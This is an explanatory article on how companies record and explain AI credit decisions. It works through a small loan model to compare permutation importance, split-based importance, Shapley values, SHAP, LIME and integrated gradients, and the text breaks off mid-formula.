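# Feature Importance and Decision Traces as Explanations of Enterprise AI Decisions, and Their Limits

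## What a company records to explain an AI decision

Feature importance and decision traces are two of the records that companies keep to explain what their automated systems decided and why. A bank that refuses a loan using a statistical model may have to explain the refusal to the customer, its own staff and its regulators. An insurer may have to do the same when its software flags a claim as possible fraud. Feature importance is a number that measures how much a model as a whole relies on one of its inputs. A decision trace is the stored record of the steps, data, rules, model versions and people that produced one decision. Companies also keep breakdowns of individual scores and the short reasons given in refusal letters. These records vary a great deal in how closely they match what the system did, and a reader usually cannot tell how close the match is from the record alone.

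In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, published a survey of 196 of them. 86% of the firms were using AI, and generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56% of the systems they reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the survey. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, a closely related category, made up 17% of uses. The comparison is rough because different firms answered each survey. Few firms let the newer systems make decisions about customers on their own. At most 9% of those that answered the detailed questions used, or expected to use within the coming year, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over several steps) for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes. Decisions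 about individual customers still seem to rest mostly on people and on narrower predictive models, such as credit scores.

### From application to decision

A lender starts with facts about the applicant. Each fact that a model uses or could use, such as income or a missed payment, is called a feature. The model is a formula or program that turns features into an output, usually a score in lending. Developers fit it to the records of past borrowers, whose outcomes they already know. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit drafted with large banks, lists the usual inputs as payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length and mix of the credit history, and recent new accounts. The model uses these to rank applicants by how likely they are to default within a certain time. The ranking is a prediction,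 and someone with an excellent score can still lose their job and default.

A score becomes a decision only when the lender applies a threshold. In FinRegLab's example, where higher scores mean lower risk, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and looks further into those in between. The lender may then apply business rules, such as a cap on the size of the loan, and may have an employee review the file. FinRegLab cautions that testing the scoring model alone will miss how far these other steps limit or override it. Likewise, even a perfect explanation of the score does not explain a refusal if a rule or a reviewer caused it.

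### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Consider a lender that records three yes-or-no features for each applicant, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- D = 1 if debt payments exceed 40% of income
- L = 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the last year
- U = 1 if card balances exceed 80% of the limit

The lender computes

Risk score = 10 + 20D + 10L + 30DL

and declines anyone who scores 50 or more. Higher means riskier here, the reverse of the usual consumer scores. The product DL equals 1 only when both flags are present, so the last term adds 30 points for the combination, on top of what each flag adds by itself. Statisticians call this an interaction.

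U does not appear in the formula, but in the lender's data it always equals D, because the same applicants have heavy debt payments and nearly full cards. Half of applicants have D = 1 and half have L = 1, independently of each other, so the four combinations of D and L are equally common.

| D | L | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | Approve |
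| 1 | 1 | 70 | Decline |

The lender therefore declines a quarter of its applicants. One of them, whose refusal needs explaining, has all three flags and scores 70. This person is called "the applicant" from here on.

Even in a model this small, the effect of a missed payment depends on the person's debts. It adds 10 points for someone with light debts and 40 for someone with heavy ones.

### Tree ensembles and language models

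Real models have more features than the loan model, and they learn interactions from data instead of having a designer specify them. For tabular data (data in rows and columns), a common choice is the tree ensemble. A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in a number. The loan model can be drawn as a tree with a question about debt payments, then one about missed payments, leading to one of four scores. An ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. Gradient boosting is a type of ensemble in which training adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Anyone can follow one tree. People can still inspect every step in an ensemble of a hundred, but nobody can understand the whole model by reading it.

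*TabTune* (2025), a paper on software for tabular models, describes boosted trees as the de facto standard for such data in research and production, but they no longer have a clear lead in accuracy. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared them with neural networks and with TabPFN, a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Boosted trees came first on 31.6% of the 1,815 datasets, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The comparison covered only small and medium-sized tables that TabPFN can handle, up to about 10,000 rows, and a large bank's loan book is far bigger. *TabArena* (2025), another benchmark, found that pretrained models were at their best on smaller datasets and that boosted trees were still strong contenders.

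A lender can use a language model without training it on the lender's own loans. Developers have already trained the model on a vast body of text, so the lender can describe an application in words and ask for a probability. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tested this on about 396,000 loans from the US platform LendingClub, with 21 features each. They trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on 80% of the loans and gave the rest to three small open language models, without examples to learn from. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen defaulted one, so guessing scores 0.5. LightGBM scored 0.73 and the language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67. The language models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the gap is poor evidence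 about current models.

What a company can record still depends on the type of model. A trained tree ensemble returns the same score each time for the same application, and an engineer can trace every branch. A language model passes text through dozens of layers with billions of parameters, and the same input will often produce similar but different outputs, as the law firm Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) points out. A language model can also write out an explanation, which a tree ensemble cannot. AlMarri and colleagues asked for an explanation with every probability the model gave.

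### Four kinds of record and the people who want them

| Record | What it contains | Example from the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-model importance | A number per feature for how much the model relies on it overall | A ranking with debt above missed payments |
| Attributions | A number per feature for its contribution to one output | A division of the 60 points between a score with no flags, 10, and the applicant's 70 |
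| Stated reasons | Phrases or sentences that give grounds for one decision | "High debt payments; recent missed payment" |
| Decision trace | The data, steps, versions, rules and people behind one decision | Inputs, model version, score of 70, threshold of 50, name of the reviewer |

Attributions need a baseline, which is the reference case or population that the analyst compares the decision with. In the table, the baseline is an applicant with no flags. Many companies compute attributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Stated reasons include reason codes, which are the stock phrases that lenders print in refusal letters, and the reasoning text that a language model writes before or with its answer.

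A person affected by an AI decision mostly wants to know the reasons for it. Debevoise gives the example of a mortgage refusal letter that cites a low credit score, a high debt-to-income ratio and insufficient collateral, and attributes the low score to two delinquent accounts and heavy use of credit. The applicant can use the letter to check the facts, decide whether to appeal, and see what to improve before reapplying. US law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons like these, but not to the weight of every factor, which would be of little use to most people.

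A reviewer at the company has to confirm or overturn the system's recommendation, and may have to defend that choice later. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, describe such staff as often comfortable with numbers but not specialists in AI. Reviewers need enough information to write a note for the file or answer a regulator's question, so a feature attribution for the specific case is more useful to them than an explanation of how boosting works.

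Model validators work independently of the developers and judge whether a model is sound before and during its use. Whole-model feature importance helps them because it can expose a model that relies on an absurd feature or on one that will not be available next year. They also want documentation of the model's theory, assumptions and limitations. The guidelines reviewed in *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, require banks to keep this documentation. Supervisors ask whether the firm understands its models and who is responsible for them. They need the decision trace to examine a disputed decision and the validators' material to examine the model in general.

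Official definitions of explainability reflect these different readers, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no agreed definition. US agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which suits a validator. Under the OECD's principles, people affected by an outcome should be able to understand how it came about, so a bank could meet either standard without meeting the other.

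A trace can also be complete without explaining why the model produced its output. Debevoise distinguishes process explainability, an account of the steps that people and software took, from model explainability, an account of the inner mechanisms behind an output. The applicant's trace might show that a certain version of the model returned a score of 70 at 10:14 on a Tuesday and that an employee confirmed the refusal at noon. Someone would still have to work out from the model why the score was 70.

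Averaged over all applicants, switching the debt flag from 0 to 1 raises the score by 35 points, and switching the missed-payment flag raises it by 25, so debt matters more to the model as a whole. But this applicant would have scored 30 without the missed payment and 20 without the heavy debts, and the lender would have approved the loan in both cases. The refusal depended on both flags, so whole-model importance does not show which one explains it either.

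### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The loan model is readable, meaning that its formula is also its explanation. Evite and colleagues put simple scorecards, single decision trees and lists of rules in this class, and note that they remain common in regulated lending because auditors can check them easily. For a large ensemble, analysts usually use a separate method to produce an explanation after the fact, called a post-hoc explanation. It summarizes the model, so it leaves out some information.

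A readable model can still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing models that researchers had treated as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. The loan formula has a milder version of this problem. Someone who glances at the term 10L will conclude that a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points, when it lowered the applicant's score by 40.

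### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguished faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can have one property without the other, and most later work depends on this distinction.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that the card balances were too close to the limit. This is true of the applicant, and any loan officer would find it plausible. Past decisions seem to confirm it, since everyone the lender ever declined had nearly full cards. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the formula does not contain U. If the applicant spends money paying the cards down to half the limit while debt payments stay above 40% of income, the next application will score 70 again.

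Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning may be the worst case where explanations have legal consequences. For example, a judge might read an explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending and take it for the model's actual reasoning. Asking people whether an explanation seems good doesn't reveal this problem, because their answers measure plausibility. People can also make better decisions with an explanation that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. The researchers imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions by trusting the model when it highlighted words, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

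Some financial firms are experimenting with language models that turn attributions or policy rules into prose for call-center staff and compliance officers. Evite and colleagues warn that this prose may be plausible without being faithful to the model. Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible for complex models. Jacovi and Goldberg call it a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose.

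### The model and the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. In the LendingClub experiment, AlMarri and colleagues found that LightGBM associated higher interest rates with a higher predicted chance of repayment. This does not show that charging more helps people repay. The model also used the platform's own risk grades, which overlap heavily with the interest rate, and the unexpected association may come from how training split their shared predictive effect. All three language models showed the opposite association on the same loans.

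The loan model has the same problem. Changing D from 1 to 0 lowers the applicant's score by 50 points, but the formula doesn't show whether a person who reduces their debt payments becomes more likely to repay. Heavy payments might cause defaults by leaving no money for emergencies, or they might only be a sign of a lost job that would cause the default anyway. Credit cards close to their limits might well push borrowers into default, although the model gives them no weight.

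## Ranking the inputs a model relies on overall

A large tree ensemble doesn't show at a glance which features it uses, as the loan formula does, so analysts compute feature importance instead. The common methods measure different things and can rank the same features in different orders. The table shows the results of five of them for the loan model. We assume that the score is exactly right for every applicant, so the model starts with no error.

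| Method | Question it answers | D | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does this model lose if the feature's values are scrambled? | 725 | 425 | 0 |
| Drop-column importance | How much accuracy does a new model lose without the feature? | 0 | 212.5 | 0 |
| Split count | How many questions in the trees are about the feature? | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total gain | How much do those questions reduce the error in training? | 306.25 | 212.5 | 0 |
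| Average absolute attribution | How far does the feature move scores, on average? | 17.5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The units differ, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance tests a finished model. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are ensembles that average many trees, each fitted to a random sample of the data. It works with any model. The documentation of a popular Python library, scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, gives the steps:

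1. Measure the model's accuracy on a set of data.
2. Shuffle one feature's column at random and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the altered data and measure its accuracy again.
4. Repeat the shuffle several times and average the loss of accuracy.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that if error is squared and the model predicts perfectly, a feature's permutation importance equals the mean squared change in the model's output when that feature is shuffled. In the loan model, a shuffled debt flag differs from the applicant's own flag half the time. When it does, the score moves by 20 points for someone without a missed payment and by 50 for someone with one, so the importance of D is ½ × (20² + 50²)/2 = 725. For L the moves are 10 and 40 points, which gives ½ × (10² + 40²)/2 = 425. Shuffling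 U doesn't change the score, so its importance is zero.

These importance scores describe one model on one dataset. The scikit-learn documentation warns that a feature with low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one. It also suggests computing importance on held-out data, which is data not used in training. If a feature matters on the training data but not on held-out data, the model may have overfitted to it, treating noise as a pattern.

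### Removing a feature and retraining

To measure drop-column importance, the analyst deletes a feature, trains a new model on the rest and compares the two models' errors. If the lender deletes D, the new model can learn the same formula with U in its place, so the mean squared error stays at zero. If the lender deletes L, the new model can do no better than predict the average score for each debt group, 15 or 50, which raises the error to 212.5. Deleting D and U together raises it to 362.5.

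The zero for D is useful to a lender deciding whether to keep paying for debt data. It doesn't describe the model now in use, which relies on D more than on any other feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call this measure "algorithm reliance" because it compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. It also takes a lot of computation, since every feature needs another round of training.

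### Counting splits and gains

Tree software can compute importance from the trees themselves, with no shuffling or retraining. The *Python API Reference* for XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting library, lists five versions. One counts the splits (the questions in the trees) that use a feature. The others give the average or total gain from those splits, or their average or total coverage, which reflects how much of the training data reaches them. The function that returns these scores counts splits by default.

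That choice can change the ranking. The loan tree splits on debts once and then on missed payments in both branches, so L ranks first by split count. D ranks first by total gain, because the debt split cuts the mean squared error by 306.25 and the two missed-payment splits cut it by a combined 212.5. A tree that split on missed payments first would produce identical scores, but D would rank first by split count. The zeros for U are also accidental, because U always equals D and the software could just as well have split on U.

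Split-based measures are biased toward features with many categories. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) demonstrated this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* by simulating small datasets with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had between 2 and 20 categories. None of the features was related to the outcome, so an unbiased measure would have given them equal scores. Over 1,000 runs, a standard random forest program split more often on the features with many categories, and a gain-based measure called Gini importance was even more strongly biased toward them. When the researchers made the two-category feature predictive, Gini importance still failed to identify it.

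A feature with two categories offers one way to split the data, a feature with four offers seven, and a feature with 20 offers more than half a million. The more splits the software tries, the more likely one of them is to look good by chance. In a loan model, this could rank an employer's name above a yes-or-no flag for a missed payment. Permutation importance had a milder problem in the same simulations. The irrelevant features averaged about zero, as they should, but those with many categories varied so much that one of them could come first in a single run. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) later introduced a fast correction for the gain-based measure, so a reader of such a ranking should ask whether the analyst used a correction.

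### Averaging attributions and plotting effects

An analyst who has attributions for many applicants can average their absolute values for each feature. The table shows these averages for Shapley values, which the next section explains, with the whole applicant population as the baseline. The average measures how far a feature moves the output, whether or not this improves the predictions. A feature that the model has overfitted can therefore have large attributions but no permutation importance on held-out data.

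Unlike these numbers, a partial dependence plot shows the direction of an effect. To make one, the analyst sets one feature to the same value for everyone, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. For D, the plot would show the average rise of 35 points but hide the interaction with missed payments. Drawing a separate line for each applicant would reveal the interaction.

### Correlated features and impossible applicants

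Half the rows the lender creates by shuffling D combine heavy debt payments with low card balances, or the reverse, and describe people who don't exist in its data. The loan formula still works on these rows because it doesn't use U. A model trained on the data had no similar rows to learn from, so its outputs for them are unreliable. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

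Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a formula with ten features, two of them strongly correlated, and trained random forests and neural networks on it. Permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above three features that had the same weight in the formula, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. With linear models, the ranking was correct. The misranking came from combining correlated features with a flexible model, which they note is very common in practice.

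The errors can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a regression with interactions to a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. Shuffling a zoning feature raised the mean squared error by about 220, which made it the most important feature. But the variance of the prices was only 84, so the model with shuffled data did much worse than guessing the average price for every house. When they allowed only realistic shuffles, the feature's importance fell to 0.72 and two others ranked higher. A random forest on the same data was much less affected.

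The same thing can happen with the loan data. A model that replaces D with 2D − U is right about every real applicant, because U equals D for all of them and 2D − U is then just D. Its permutation importance for D is 2,900, four times the original model's. It also gives some of the impossible applicants a score of 120, although no real applicant scores above 70.

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among people who match on the other features. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) develops a version of this for random forests, and Fisher and colleagues define one for any model. The resulting score measures how much the model relies on information that only this feature supplies. In the loan data, applicants who match on U also match on D, so shuffling D among them changes no values and its importance falls from 725 to 0.

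Two recent papers criticize this result as too low. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that conditional shuffling estimates the same quantity as dropping the feature and refitting the model, and can badly underrate correlated features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports similar underestimates from most drop-column measures and from a Shapley-based one. Both papers propose replacements. However, a validator who wants to know what the model uses needs the 725, while someone who wants to know what only D can provide needs the 0, so no single number can serve both.

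*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated permutation scores. Analysts can also shuffle correlated features together. Shuffling D and U this way gives each applicant both flags from the same person, which creates no impossible applicants and gives 725 for the pair. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle features in pairs and then retrain the model.

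### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

Suppose another developer builds a copy of the loan model that uses U in place of D. It gives every applicant the same score and decision, but its permutation importance is 725 for U and 0 for D. A third developer uses the average of D and U. Shuffling either flag now changes the score by half as much, so the squared change falls to a quarter, about 181 for each flag, and missed payments rank first at 425. In a more extreme example from scikit-learn, every feature in a random forest trained on breast cancer data looks unimportant because so many of them overlap. Correlation can therefore make a feature look too important when shuffling forces the model to extrapolate, or less important than it is when the model spreads its reliance over several features.

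Statisticians call the existence of many different but equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. Fisher and colleagues respond to it by reporting a range. They define model reliance as the model's error with the feature scrambled divided by its ordinary error, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. The analyst picks a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and considers every model in the class whose error is at most ε above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance among them:

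MCR(ε) = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f with error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε

If a feature's minimum importance across good models is high, they all rely on it heavily, and if its maximum is low, none of them relies on it much. The perfect loan model has zero error, so importance can't be calculated as a ratio to that error, but the difference in error works just as well. Across models that use a weighted average of D and U, the importance of D ranges from 0 to 725.

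Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect it, so they studied models that predicted its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among models whose error was within about 10% of the reference model's, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offenses and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex probably play at most a modest role in the scores. That conclusion depends on at least one of these models relying on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company could check.

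Ranges for single features also hide trade-offs. An accurate loan model can omit either D or U, but not both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each good model's reliance on all features together, so an analyst can see that reliance on D rises as reliance on U falls.

### Cause, discrimination and proxies

A feature can rank high without causing the outcome. Strobl and colleagues cite research in which hospitals with more complications after surgery also had more deaths. The hospitals that treated the sickest patients had more of both, and the association disappeared once researchers compared patients who were equally ill. Complications would still rank high in a model with no measure of illness, because they would help it predict deaths.

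Fisher and colleagues worked out when permutation importance reflects causal effects. The model has to match the true average outcome for every kind of person, and no unmeasured factor may influence both the feature and the outcome. Every kind of person must also have some chance of either value of the feature. The loan data don't meet the last condition because nobody with nearly full cards has light debt payments, so no analysis of these data alone can separate the effects of card balances from those of debt payments.

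A feature's high rank doesn't prove discrimination. Importance scores have no sign and average over everyone, so they don't show which group a feature hurts. If postcode comes first in a lender's ranking, the lender should look for evidence of discrimination by comparing approval rates and errors between groups.

A low rank for a protected trait such as race is no better as a defense against a charge of discrimination. Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that deleting the trait from the data does not stop a model from using it, because other features can act as proxies that carry much of the same information. In the COMPAS study, prior offenses counted as an acceptable feature, but Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that prior misdemeanor convictions may partly stand in for race, because arrest rates differ between groups. The upper limit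 of 1.56 for race and sex leaves out any influence race has through prior offenses.

Proxies can rank low when a model spreads its reliance among several of them. If D and U both tracked membership of a protected group, each would rank below missed payments in the model that averages them, although together they matter most. Proxies can also rank low because they affect few people. Suppose the lender adds 40 points for a foreign credit history, which could stand in for national origin, and 1% of applicants have one. The feature's permutation importance would be about 32, far below the 425 for missed payments. Yet for an applicant who would otherwise score 30, it would raise the score to 70 and change an approval to a refusal.

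Ferrara proposes using attributions instead of ranks. An auditor trains a second model to predict each person's protected group from the attributions alone. If it does better than chance, the first model's attributions differ between groups, even if approval rates are equal. Ferrara treats this as proof of unequal treatment, which seems too strong. If heavy debts are more common in one group, the attributions for debt will help predict who belongs to it, even though the lender applies the same formula to everyone. Whether the lender may use debt this way is a legal question that the test can't settle.

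## Attributing one decision to its inputs

An attribution method divides one applicant's score among that applicant's features. The best-known method, SHAP, is based on a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a payout among people who earned it together. For the refused applicant in the loan model, the same rule can rank either heavy debts or the missed payment first, depending on choices that readers of the result rarely see.

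### Sharing a payout

Suppose players can form groups, and v(S) is the payout a group S can earn. To apply Shapley's rule to a model, the analyst treats each feature as a player and lets v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present. The absent features still need values, because a model can't run on an incomplete application. The simplest choice is to copy those values from a reference applicant.

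Take a reference applicant with no flags, who scores 10. Adding only the refused applicant's debt flag raises the score to 30, adding only the missed payment raises it to 20, and adding both raises it to 70. What each flag adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | D adds | L adds |
|---|---|---|
| D, then L | 20 | 40 |
| L, then D | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 60, the gap between the two applicants' scores. With n features, the value of feature i is its average contribution over all n! orders:

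φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], over all groups S without i

The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The features in S can be arranged in |S|! ways, and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the group S.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

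- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole payout.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines the proof, which is easy to follow in the loan model. Above the reference score of 10, the formula adds 20 points for D, 10 points for L and another 30 points for having both. Each of these three pieces can be treated as a separate game. The dummy and efficiency axioms give all 20 points to D in the first game and all 10 to L in the second. In the third, neither flag adds points without the other, so symmetry splits the 30 points equally. Additivity then gives D 20 + 15 = 35 and L 10 + 15 = 25. Any game can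 be broken into pieces like these, so the four axioms always leave only one answer.

### SHAP and absent features

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per feature, and argued that only Shapley values give these numbers three desirable properties. Local accuracy means the starting value and the feature numbers add up to the model's output. Missingness means an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's number doesn't fall.

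Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a gap in that argument. The proof also needs symmetry, because a method that always adds the features in one fixed order has the three properties too, and in the loan model it could give D 20 points and L 40.

SHAP replaces the single reference applicant with a population. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the applicant's values for the features in S. With no features known, this is the average score, 32.5, so the attributions have to account for the other 37.5 points. The definition is hard to compute, because the analyst has to know how the absent features vary among people who share the known ones. Lundberg and Lee therefore assumed in their approximations that features are independent of each other. This left two versions of SHAP:

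- The interventional version draws the absent features from the whole population, regardless of the known features.
- The conditional version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the known features.

For the loan model, the two versions give these average scores:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| D | 50 | 50 |
| L | 45 | 45 |
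| U | 32.5 | 50 |
| D and U | 50 | 50 |
| D and L | 70 | 70 |
| L and U | 45 | 70 |
| All three | 70 | 70 |

The two versions differ in the rows where U is known and D is not. In the interventional version, the analyst learns nothing from U because the formula doesn't use card balances. In the conditional version, an analyst who knows that the cards are nearly full can infer that debt payments are heavy too.

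In the interventional version, U never adds anything, so it gets 0. D adds 17.5 points if it comes before L and 25 if it comes after, an average of 21.25. L adds 12.5 points if it comes before D and 20 if it comes after, an average of 16.25.

The conditional version requires averaging over all six orders of the three features. D adds 17.5 in the two orders where it comes first and 25 in the order L, D, U. In the other three it comes after U and adds nothing, so its average is 60/6 = 10. Swapping D and U gives the same figures, so U also gets 10. L adds 12.5 in the two orders where it comes first and 20 in the other four, so its average is 17.5.

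| Version | D | L | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 21.25 | 16.25 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Conditional | 10 | 17.5 | 10 | 37.5 |

Both versions satisfy Shapley's axioms for their own v(S), and the attributions in both add up correctly. Yet the top reason changes from heavy debts to the missed payment, and a feature the model doesn't use receives more than a quarter of the credit.

The names vary between papers, so the definition of v(S) is a more reliable guide than the label. Some researchers call the conditional version "observational". *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "random" for drawing absent features without regard to the known ones, and keeps "interventional" for a method that follows the causal links among the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calls this last method "causal", because "interventional" had come to mean changing a program's inputs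 rather than changing things in the world.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline matters as much as the version. These are the applicant's attributions against several baselines, with U at zero throughout:

| Compared with | Baseline score | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with no flags | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Applicant with a missed payment only | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Applicant with heavy debts and full cards | 30 | 0 | 40 |
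| All approved applicants | 20 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| All applicants | 32.5 | 21.25 | 16.25 |

The last two rows are averages of comparisons with individuals. D gets 35, 50, 0 and 0 when the applicant is compared with the four kinds of applicant in the data, where the last 0 is for people identical to the applicant. The average of these is 21.25, which is the interventional value.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a baseline to suit the person who will read the explanation. A refused applicant can earn a diploma but can't change their age, so the baseline could be a reference applicant of the same age, and the method would then attribute nothing to age. In the loan model, the applicant can't undo a missed payment. If the reference applicant also missed one, the method attributes all 50 points to debts, which the applicant may be able to reduce.

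*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favors the average output as a baseline, because a single reference case can be arbitrary. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that there may be no possible case with the average output. No loan applicant scores 32.5, for example. A lender that refuses most people could also have an average score above its threshold for refusal. Its attributions would then explain why someone scored worse than a typical refused applicant, when the person wanted to know why they weren't approved. Using approved applicants as the baseline avoids this problem.

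### What the computation costs

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every group of features, and n features form 2ⁿ groups. That is eight groups for the loan model, about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. Calculating v(S) for one group may require running the model on hundreds of reference applicants. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

One alternative is to draw random orders and average what each feature adds. The estimate has no systematic error, but it varies from run to run, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. If two features have similar attributions, a different random seed can reverse their ranking.

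Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. Each data point is a group of features, coded 1 for present and 0 for absent, and the regression predicts v(S) from those codes. The weight of each group is

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of groups of that size. The empty and full groups have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the baseline and the applicant's score exactly. Against the applicant with no flags, the fit has to start at 10 and end at 70. D alone adds 20 and L alone adds 10, which leaves 30 points unexplained. The two single-feature groups have equal weight, so the regression divides the shortfall equally and arrives at 35 and 25 again. With many features, the software uses a sample of the groups. It works with any model, but each sampled group means more runs of the model.

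TreeSHAP is much faster for tree ensembles. At each split, groups that contain the feature used there follow the applicant's branch, and the other groups divide between both branches. The algorithm tracks all the groups together as it moves down the tree, so it doesn't have to list them. Its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the leaves per tree, and the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, this product is 400,000, whether the lender has 30 features or 300.

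TreeSHAP also comes in two versions. The interventional version fills in absent features with values from a set of reference applicants. When a split uses an absent feature, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training data at that split. Kumar and colleagues class the path-dependent version as conditional but note that it can't credit a feature the trees never use. On the loan tree, it gives 21.25, 16.25 and 0, the same as the interventional version, although the true conditional values are 10, 17.5 and 10.

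The results are exact only for the chosen v(S) and baseline. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's output with exact values for small yes-or-no models, treating every combination of inputs as equally likely. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a year older than SHAP. It replaces the model with a simpler one that is roughly right near the applicant:

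1. Create neighbors of the applicant by changing some of the features.
2. Run the model on each neighbor.
3. Give more weight to neighbors that are closer to the applicant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the results.
5. Report its coefficients as the attributions.

If the lender uses the four combinations of D and L as neighbors and weights them equally, the best linear fit is 2.5 + 35D + 25L. It predicts 62.5 for the applicant, who scored 70, and is also off by 7.5 points in the other three cases, because no linear formula can reproduce the interaction between D and L. Here the slopes equal the Shapley values computed against the applicant with no flags. Kernel SHAP avoids the error for the applicant by forcing the fit to match the scores with both flags and with none.

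Weighting nearby cases more heavily reduces the error but changes the attributions. If each changed flag halves a neighbor's weight, the fit becomes −3.3 + 40D + 30L and predicts 66.7. With tighter weights, the slopes approach 50 and 40, the effects of removing one flag at a time, and the prediction approaches the real score of 70. LIME's weights are a judgment call, and Lundberg and Lee show that such choices generally break local accuracy, consistency or both. A lender that uses LIME should therefore report how far the simple model's prediction is from the real score.

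Integrated gradients suits neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. The analyst moves in a straight line from a reference case x′ to the case x, measures at each point how steeply the output changes with each feature, and adds up the results:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

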